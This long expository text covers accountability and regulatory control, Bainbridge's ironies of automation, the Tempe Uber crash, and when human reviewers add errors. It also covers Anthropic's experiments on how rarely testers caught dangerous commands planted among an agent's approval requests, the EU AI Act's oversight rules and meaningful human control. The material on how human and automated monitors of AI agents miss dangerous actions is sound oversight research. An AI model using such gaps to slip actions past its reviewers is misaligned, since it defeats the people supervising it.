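Law also works by making people answer for what they have done. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

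The definition is deliberately narrow. A ministry that publishes all its data is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific forum can examine its conduct. Public consultation is not accountability either, because it takes place before there is any conduct to justify. The possibility of consequences separates being held to account from giving a voluntary briefing. They need not be legal penalties, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but their findings can lead parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency.

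Bovens also argues that accountability is only one form of control. A minister who orders a water company to close a contaminated well controls the supply even if the company never has to justify its conduct.

Accountability is a method of control, but a relationship can meet Bovens's definition of accountability without giving the forum much control. A hearing cannot change what an official has already done. It can affect conduct only if the official expected, when acting, to have to answer for it, or if someone acts differently next time. A minister with a large and loyal majority may have to explain a decision, face hostile questions and risk dismissal in principle, yet ignore parliament's criticism. The forum may also not be seeking a particular result. A court that reviews the closure of a railway line decides whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the line should stay open.

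Accountability can also change behaviour in unintended ways. A British law of 1997 required the police to record the names and addresses of child sex offenders. Hood and Rothstein found that the police, probation and welfare services then risked more blame if someone on the register offended again. These services adopted checklists and written procedures, and many of the officials interviewed said these would help to defend them if that happened. Local police and probation officials leaned towards caution and classed many released offenders as high risk, and a few councils refused to house such people. Hood and Rothstein conclude that a wish to limit blame explained the responses better than any other value. They examined only three regimes under strong pressure for openness, so they cannot say how common this is. The pattern resembles Goodhart's problem with targets, because a decision that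 is easy to defend is not always the one that best protects the public.

The American political scientist Jonathan Koppell gives a simpler formula: if X can induce the behaviour of Y, then X controls Y and Y is accountable to X. Control and accountability are then the same relationship, which implies that a bank clerk who empties the till at gunpoint is accountable to the robber. But accountability usually means owing someone an explanation, and the clerk owes one to the bank, not the robber.

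Koppell's formula covers only one of his five dimensions of accountability. The others are transparency, liability, responsibility and responsiveness. The formula is still a useful check on Bovens's definition. If a parliament has questioned ministers every week for ten years and none of them has ever acted differently as a result, the procedure may satisfy Bovens's definition, but it lacks the effect on behaviour that Koppell's formula requires.

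### Before, during and after

The political scientist Madalina Busuioc classifies control by when it takes place. Her scheme concerns a principal who has delegated a task to an agent, but it also fits the history of pesticide regulation.

| Timing | What the controller does | Pesticide example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (ex ante) | Sets the limits within which others may act | Officials approve a pesticide before farmers use it | The controller has to foresee the problem |
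| During (ongoing) | Steers others while they act | Ministers advise suppliers which limit to meet | The controller shares responsibility for the result |
| Afterwards (ex post) | Demands an account and may impose consequences | A water company has to explain a breach | The harm may already have happened |

Until the 1980s Britain relied mainly on approving pesticides in advance. But an official who approves a product cannot know how much of it will reach drinking water, because that depends on how much farmers use and where the rain carries it.

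Ongoing control can make later accountability harder, because the supervisor helped to make the decisions under review. For example, ministers who had told suppliers to ignore the European limit were badly placed to punish them for breaching it.

Control after the event works best when the same people will act again, the harm is small enough to repair and those responsible can pay for it. A restaurant that loses customers after a poor hygiene report can clean its kitchen. After a nuclear accident, no penalty could undo the damage, and the company might be unable to pay it. This is a strong reason to license nuclear plants before they open, even though the licensing authority will miss some dangers.

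### Inspections and complaints

Anyone who monitors conduct also has to decide where to look. In 1984 the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz considered a common complaint that Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies, and distinguished two methods of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to detect violations and complain about them, and responds when they do.

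McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had not neglected oversight but preferred to rely on complaints rather than routine investigations. Responding to complaints takes legislators less time and directs them to the violations that voters care about. An observer who counts only routine investigations would therefore underestimate how much oversight takes place.

Regulators who oversee companies face a similar choice. Complaints work well when people can notice a problem, know whom to tell and have the means to pursue the matter. Rail passengers can do this when their train is cancelled, but water customers cannot taste a pesticide at 0.1 parts per billion. They could complain about it only after the law had required companies to test the water and disclose the results. Complaints about hidden harms therefore depend on routine measurement. They may also come too late to prevent harm if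 the first sign of trouble is an explosion.

The two methods can lead to different treatment of the same conduct. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who developed the theory of "responsive regulation", recommend that regulators begin with advice and move to warnings, fines and loss of a licence only if a company fails to respond. The threat of severe penalties should make most companies cooperate at the advice stage. Scott cites evidence from Neil Gunningham and Richard Johnstone that workplace safety inspectors often depart from this sequence. They mostly gave advice on routine visits but responded to reports of injuries almost exclusively with punitive measures.

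When penalties mostly follow injuries, two factories with the same unguarded machine may be treated very differently because a worker at one of them was unlucky. There are reasons to treat them differently, since an injury is evidence of danger and victims have a claim to justice. But managers may conclude that an unguarded machine carries little legal risk until someone is hurt. To prevent injuries, inspectors also need to be willing to impose penalties after routine visits.

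### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators also have to decide when in a technology's life to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that there may be no good time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

This combines four claims, two about the early period and two about the later one. The histories of petrol additives and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, provide a test of each claim.

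A new technology may be technically easy to change but stay the same because those who want the change lack the power or evidence to insist on it. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead stopped engines from knocking. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, New York City banned the fuel and the manufacturer suspended sales. Few motorists depended on leaded petrol, so it was still technically easy to abandon. But sales resumed in 1926, after a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban.

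**Its effects are unknown at that stage.** This was true of CFCs, which came into use around 1930 as a safer alternative to poisonous refrigerants. Nobody suspected until 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. It was only partly true of leaded petrol. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, and some publicly opposed the fuel, but they had no proof that the small amounts in exhaust fumes would harm the public. In such cases it is hard to decide how much evidence justifies action, and Collingridge's account can make this difficulty look like simple ignorance.

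Effects do not become known through the passage of time alone. Scientists had known since about the early 1970s that benzene, which comes mainly from vehicle exhausts, causes cancer, but Hood and Rothstein report that until the 1990s there was little or no information on how much of it was in Britain's air. Regulators could have been measuring it during those two decades. One of Hood and Rothstein's interviewees recalled that benzene reached the political agenda only in the late 1980s, when a petrochemical company objected to plans to reduce lead in petrol because this would increase benzene emissions.

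**Change is costly by then.** The history of leaded petrol supports this premise. Refineries and engines had come to depend on it, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. CFCs are a counterexample. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and industrialised countries had ended nearly all production by 1996, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. In 1997 the British government set a benzene target that would take effect only in 2004, when it expected new engines and fuels to have made the target easy to meet. Hood and Rothstein call this "inertia compliance". Waiting made the change cheaper, but people continued to breathe the benzene in the meantime.

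The Collingridge dilemma is common but not inevitable. Governments can weaken it by measuring effects early and keeping alternatives available. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be harmful. Engineers deal with delayed feedback in a similar way, by avoiding large commitments based on old information. However, a society that keeps several alternatives open gives up some of the savings from investing in only one.

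### The case against governance as control

A tradition that began with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann denies what the discussion so far has assumed, that a government with enough skill can direct a company or an industry. Luhmann described modern society as a set of separate systems, including law, politics and the economy, each of which interprets events in its own terms. Law, for instance, classifies conduct as lawful or unlawful, while the economy deals in payments. Vermaßen, in *Gesellschaftliche Integration durch systemische Resonanz?*, describes this as a society without a "top" or a "centre" from which anyone could steer the rest.

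In Scott's example from regulation, politicians pass a law with criminal penalties to stop a harmful practice. The courts then apply it according to the general principles of criminal law, such as proof of intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which protect defendants and may defeat the politicians' purpose. A company that is fined may treat the fine as one more cost of doing business. At each step the message affects the recipient, but the recipient does not simply carry it out as an instruction.

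Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist who developed Luhmann's ideas, concluded that attempts to regulate other social systems through law tend to fail in one of three ways: the system ignores the law, the law damages the system, or the effort damages the law itself. Teubner recommended indirect methods, such as requiring companies to set up their own procedures for dealing with a problem. Watson and Brezovec (2025) go further and call control a fantasy. They argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system and should therefore aim for "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic.

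Black reaches a related conclusion without relying on Luhmann. In her "decentred" view of regulation, no single body has all the knowledge needed to solve a complex problem, or enough of an overview to use every available instrument. Power is spread just as widely among companies, trade associations, courts, agencies and campaign groups, which depend on one another and can each limit what the others achieve. Governments are subject to this power too, as when credit-rating agencies judge their bonds. In this view, all these parties produce regulation together.

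Hood and Rothstein tested a version of Luhmann's theory by comparing three predictions of how organisations would respond to demands for openness. Organisations might simply comply, turn every demand to their own purposes, or resist at first and retreat in stages. They found evidence for each prediction in all three regimes, and a mixture of the last two fitted best. Drinking water is the hardest case for the theory, because the companies ended up meeting an externally imposed limit that ministers had resisted for years. A follower of Luhmann could reply that the companies complied only once the price rules had made compliance affordable in their own terms. That is a fair description of events, but it also describes how an outside authority secured compliance.

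### How much of the dispute is verbal

Chin and colleagues reply similarly to Watson and Brezovec, arguing that attunement is an ordinary way to exercise control because an organisation can direct others indirectly by setting suitable constraints and incentives. They accept that rigid managerial control often fails in politics, but not that every kind of control does. They describe the disagreement as "in a sense, one of framing", with one side emphasising the limits of outside intervention and the other what it can still achieve.

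Much of the dispute is about wording. Both sides could agree on every fact about the water companies and still disagree on whether the authorities controlled them or only disturbed them successfully. Black is even closer to Chin and colleagues. She denies that the state has a monopoly on control, but her definition of regulation still includes the deliberate attempt to change behaviour, and she considers the choice of label secondary.

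Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same words. For example, people would still disagree about how reliably an outsider can predict a system's response. This is a factual question, and the answer is probably different for public opinion than for a water monopoly with a handful of measurable outputs.

Whether an authority counts as in control also depends on which goals it chooses. An authority that can act only in ways that suit an industry's own logic may reliably achieve modest aims but be unable to pursue others. It might get banks to report their risks more fully, for example, but not to become less interested in profit. Chin and colleagues allow for this by requiring that goals be plausibly attainable. The requirement is reasonable, but it lets an authority count as in control simply because it has given up the aims that the industry would resist.

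The dispersed power Black describes also makes it hard to say who is in control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so some person or group has to hold the goal, even if the group is large and loosely organised. Where many bodies regulate one another, the outcome may be one that none of them chose. Better incentives would not settle who controlled that outcome, because there may have been nobody in a position to design the incentives.

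## What human supervisors of automation can and cannot do

When lawmakers or companies are unsure what an automated system will do, they often appoint a person to watch it. The appointment does not give that person the four things any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a process model.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe a supervisor as in, on or out of the loop. The simplest way to tell these positions apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

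Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. An employee is in the loop if the refusal goes out only after they approve it, and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless they cancel it. If the software sends the refusal immediately and the employee reads about it in a monthly report, the employee is out of the loop, because they cannot change that decision. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an operator who could still intervene but has lost track of what the process is doing.

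Waiting for a person's approval is not always the safer default. While the operator hesitates, the wait keeps a weapon from doing harm but makes an emergency brake useless.

People on the loop exercise what engineers call supervisory control. They set goals for the automation, watch it and intervene when needed. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of MIT developed the idea in the 1960s while studying how someone on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to go there and back, so an operator who tried to steer the arm continuously would overcorrect. They addressed this by having the operator send short-term goals to a computer near the arm, which made the quick corrections.

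In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation, in a study of underwater vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
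| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if the action can still be stopped, otherwise out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Usually out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Usually out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

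The scale mainly ranks how a system chooses and carries out an action. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. A hospital scanner might gather images automatically, highlight suspicious areas and leave the diagnosis entirely to a doctor. The doctor's decision is at level 1, but a doctor who looks only at the highlighted areas has less than full control over it.

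Even four separate levels leave out time and workload. An employee who must approve a loan refusal every four seconds is using a level 5 system. A colleague who has a whole day to cancel a refusal has more control, even though the colleague's system is more automated, at level 6.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that supervision will disappoint its designers is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants such as chemical works. Designers automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operators must do the remaining tasks, watch the automation and take over when it fails.

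Automation takes away the practice that operators need to take over from it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Practice teaches operators how large a correction to make and when, and this skill fades with disuse. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

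Operators also lose their sense of the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. The automation may also have compensated for the developing fault, hiding it until compensation no longer worked. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, even though their skills have declined.

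According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over that task, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Where a computer makes better decisions than people do, a supervisor also cannot check each one in real time, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

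Her evidence concerns the separate steps of this argument, so it does not settle whether automation causes more accidents overall. Suppose manual operators face 100 dangerous situations a year and mishandle 2 per cent of them, causing two accidents. If automation handles 95 of these situations and the unpractised operators mishandle 20 per cent of the other five, there is only one accident. The plant is safer even though its operators are ten times as likely to mishandle a situation. Her argument does undermine a safety case that assumes operators will be as good a backup as before.

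Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

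### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

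| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software changes the classification several times, discarding her earlier positions each time | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an "unknown object" | Looking down |
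| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Uber had suppressed the braking to stop the car from reacting violently to false alarms, and had programmed the car not to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The operator was therefore on the loop for ordinary driving, which continued if she did nothing, but in the loop for hard braking before an unavoidable collision, which the car would not do without her.

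The crash illustrates five conditions for effective supervision: time, information, understanding, authority and willingness to act.

Only a driver already watching the road would have had enough time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, bringing the pedestrian into an attentive driver's normal field of view. The driver would then have had about two seconds to begin full braking in time to stop short of her. The alert came 1.8 seconds after that opportunity had passed.

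The operator could see the road, which was adequately lit, but the car gave her very little information. Its tablet showed the route and the car's movement. She had no indication that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead, or that it had begun to suppress the brakes.

Her understanding is harder to assess. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. But after many uneventful trips, an operator can come to believe that the car does not need watching. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at detecting automation failures as the failures become rarer.

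The driver responsible for supervising the car had full authority to take control, and could have done so immediately by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. But she was streaming a television show on her phone instead of supervising, and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

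Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not explain the operator's distraction, because the software had been driving continuously for only about 19 minutes and the show had been playing for the whole trip. Uber had made distraction easier by removing the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor.

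The NTSB described Uber's system as Level 4 in intent on the car industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Cars at that level are not supposed to need constant human monitoring. The level described what Uber hoped to build, so it did not show that the safety of the test depended on a person who had to watch all the time.

An automatic response might have saved the pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result could have been worse, but the findings support Bainbridge's view that a machine should handle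 failures that develop within seconds.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active and put a second operator back in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds and reports them to a supervisor.

### When checking adds errors

Many supervisors review decisions at a desk, with more time than a driver has, and governments have relied heavily on them. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected, and that the promise of oversight could help justify using bad algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked before they adopted an algorithm.

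Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so the exact averages are out of date and AI is now better than people at more tasks.

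A competent reviewer can make a good system worse. If a program makes 10,000 decisions and 1 per cent are wrong, it makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the sound decisions removes 60 errors and adds 495, which raises the total to 535.

| | 100 wrong decisions | 9,900 sound decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrules | 60 corrected | 495 overturned |
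| Reviewer accepts | 40 remain wrong | 9,405 remain sound |

The reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 wrong decisions but introduces 495 new ones, raising the total to 535. Only about one in nine of the reviewer's interventions is right.

If e is the program's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of sound decisions that the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

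e·c > (1 − e)·f

This reviewer helps only if the program's error rate, e, is above about 7.7 per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6 per cent of sound decisions to help. Improving the program therefore makes it harder for an equally careful reviewer to help.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. The review is still worth having if missing a wrong decision is more than 8.25 times (495 divided by 60) as bad as overturning a sound one. This could be true when the program approves surgery and overruling it only means another scan.

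An organisation can also send the 555 overruled decisions to a second reviewer instead of reversing them immediately. If that reviewer is equally accurate and judges independently, the two reviews together correct 36 errors and overturn about 25 sound decisions. This reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to about 89.

### Experiments with professional reviewers and AI agents

The example assumes that reviewers are better at spotting wrong decisions than sound ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The researchers used a generic AI that discriminated and another they had programmed to be fair.

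Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. They rejected nearly half of its recommendations, so they were not simply deferring to it, but their rejections did not counteract the discrimination. If they were as likely to reject a correct recommendation as a wrong one, c and f in the formula would be equal, and their review would help only if more than half the recommendations were wrong.

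Discrimination may be hard for supervisors to catch partly because it is a pattern across many applicants. A reviewer who sees one rejected woman cannot know whether the system would have accepted a man with the same record, though someone who audits a thousand decisions together can find out. In interviews, the professionals also put their company's interests before fairness, according to a European Commission summary, which concludes that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, which human supervision had not done.

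Reviewers do better in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Experts may succeed when they have information about a case that the algorithm lacks, which is different from understanding the algorithm. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions.

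AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, provide evidence on a much larger scale. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the actions are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

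Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

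The results also show that the testers would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a person to an automated check can therefore improve safety less than their separate catch rates suggest.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was replacing the approval requests with the automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the automated check wrongly blocked in the experiment (f in the formula). But a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that people protecting their own files could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

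Users examine larger decisions more critically. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single actions. Some users surely reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contains an error. Still, plans appear less often than requests to run a command, and their consequences are easier to judge.

Experienced users seem to prefer supervising an agent (being "on the loop") to approving its actions (being "in the loop"). An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. In August 2026, Anthropic also moved most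 individual users from approving to supervising, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 26* of the same text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

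None of these rules applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

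The five conditions from the Tempe crash show where the requirements are strong.

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A stop button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state | How long a reviewer must have, and how many cases one person may handle |
| Information | Interface tools, and the means to interpret outputs and detect anomalies | Whether the reviewer sees evidence that does not come from the system |
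| Understanding | Knowledge of the system's capacities and limits, and awareness of over-reliance | How often the reviewer must practise |
| Authority | The ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system | Very little |
| Willingness to act | Necessary support from the deployer | Whether the reviewer's employer rewards or punishes overriding |

Authority is the easiest of these for a lawmaker to grant and an inspector to check. The Tempe operator had both authority and a stop button. A court could interpret "effectively" to cover the open questions about time and workload, but a company designing a system now has no figure to work to.

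Making people aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, is also a modest remedy. The testers performed worse after 50 requests, which looks more like fatigue or habit than ignorance, and people who know about a habit do not necessarily break it. Limiting the number of requests would address the cause more directly.

Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each had the accuracy of the reviewer in the earlier example and judged independently, both would miss 16 per cent of false matches, compared with 40 per cent for one reviewer. Together they would also reject nearly 10 per cent of correct matches, up from 5 per cent. Accepting more of these rejections is sensible if a false match could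 lead to an innocent person being detained. But national or EU law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are the areas where a false match can lead to detention.

The effectiveness of oversight can be measured. A bank could insert known errors among the recommendations shown to its reviewers, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many they catch. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the bank could estimate their catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It would also need a sample of sound decisions to find out how many the reviewers overturn. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. A bank can avoid most of that problem by spreading the planted errors thinly over several months and correcting them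 before any customer receives a decision.

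## Meaningful human control as responsiveness to human reasons

Article 14 relies on people who watch a system while it is in use, but the people with the most control over it may be elsewhere, for example at the company that designed it. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology have proposed a notion of control that includes these people, because it depends on whose reasons the system responds to. They developed it for a debate about weapons.

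### The phrase and its first definition

In 2013, the British weapons policy campaign group Article 36 began to call for "meaningful human control" over attacks by autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. That same year, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss these weapons, and many diplomats and academics adopted the phrase.

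The word "meaningful" ruled out token control, such as that of a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. It left open what would be enough. In a 2015 primer, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
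- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

Engineers and trainers appear in this list only as people who equip the operator. That suits a soldier with a missile launcher better than a national air defence system. In such a system, ministers set the rules for opening fire, programmers decide how the software classifies aircraft, a commander chooses the area to defend and an operator switches the system on. Each shapes the attack, but perhaps none makes an informed decision about the particular aircraft. The components don't help anyone judge whether these people have divided control sensibly.

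Scholars also disagreed about how close in time to an attack a person must be involved. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell wanted someone to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Mark Roorda argued that commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even if nobody was involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that such proposals are hard to assess without a theory of control, and they took one from the philosophy of free will.

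### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published a theory in 1998 of when people are morally responsible for their everyday actions. They called the kind of control that responsibility requires "guidance control" and gave it two conditions.

The first concerns the mechanism that produces the action, such as deliberation, habit or craving. It must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and recognise a strong reason to help, but be unable to go outside because of the phobia.

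The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and is still responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons flexibly, but through a mechanism that somebody else implanted.

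A person can have guidance control without the power to bring about a different result. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner who steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor would have turned the car right if she had tried to do something else. She still guides the car, because it turns as a result of her own decision, which is responsive to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory by treating machines as part of the mechanism through which people act. If a commander carries out a decision through a drone, the drone's software must also respond to reasons, and somebody must accept the whole arrangement as their own.

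### The tracking and tracing conditions

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to "be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The system must meet this condition however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect, and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does.

"Tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target. A targeting system tracks P only if both of these are true:

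- If P were true, the system would register that children are present.
- If P were false, the system would not register it.

These statements cover situations that may never have arisen, so a good record is not enough to establish them. For example, researchers trained an image classifier on photographs in which the wolves mostly stood in snow and the huskies did not. It sorted similar photographs well, but it did so by detecting snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

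To meet the tracking condition, the weapon must register the children's presence and treat it as a reason not to attack, as the people responsible for the weapon would. Its behaviour must also change if their relevant reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect people to set a reasonable threshold for each use rather than demand perfection, so systems that work with probabilities can qualify.

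The tracing condition concerns the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system. At least one of them must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects, given their role.

The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. The condition fails if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

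The name "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving, where philosophers trace responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink. Van den Hoven applies the same reasoning to airline pilots, who rely on a collision-avoidance system in emergencies and have no time to question it. Pilots therefore have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If a pilot did everything right and the system was faulty, responsibility may trace back to its designers.

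### Four test cases

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control. The table applies them to four invented cases.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A car swerves towards a cyclist, and its attentive driver has no time to react | Fails | Met if, for example, an engineer knew of the danger and accepted responsibility |
| An unattended storm barrier closes whenever a flood threatens the city, as its designers rightly intended | Met | Met through the designers |
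| A bank uses a lending program that nobody involved understands | Nobody can verify it | Fails |
| A hospital's bed-allocation program follows the finance office's aims instead of the doctors' | Depends on whose reasons are relevant | Met if someone understands the program and accepts responsibility |

The first result would be the same whether or not the driver was paying attention. The car did not respond to a reason that the driver, its designers and the traffic authorities would all have recognised. If it had swerved away from the cyclist instead, it would have tracked their reasons, even though the driver had just as little time. Judging control this way is clearly better than judging it by whether someone was watching, because it directs attention to the software and the people who approved it.

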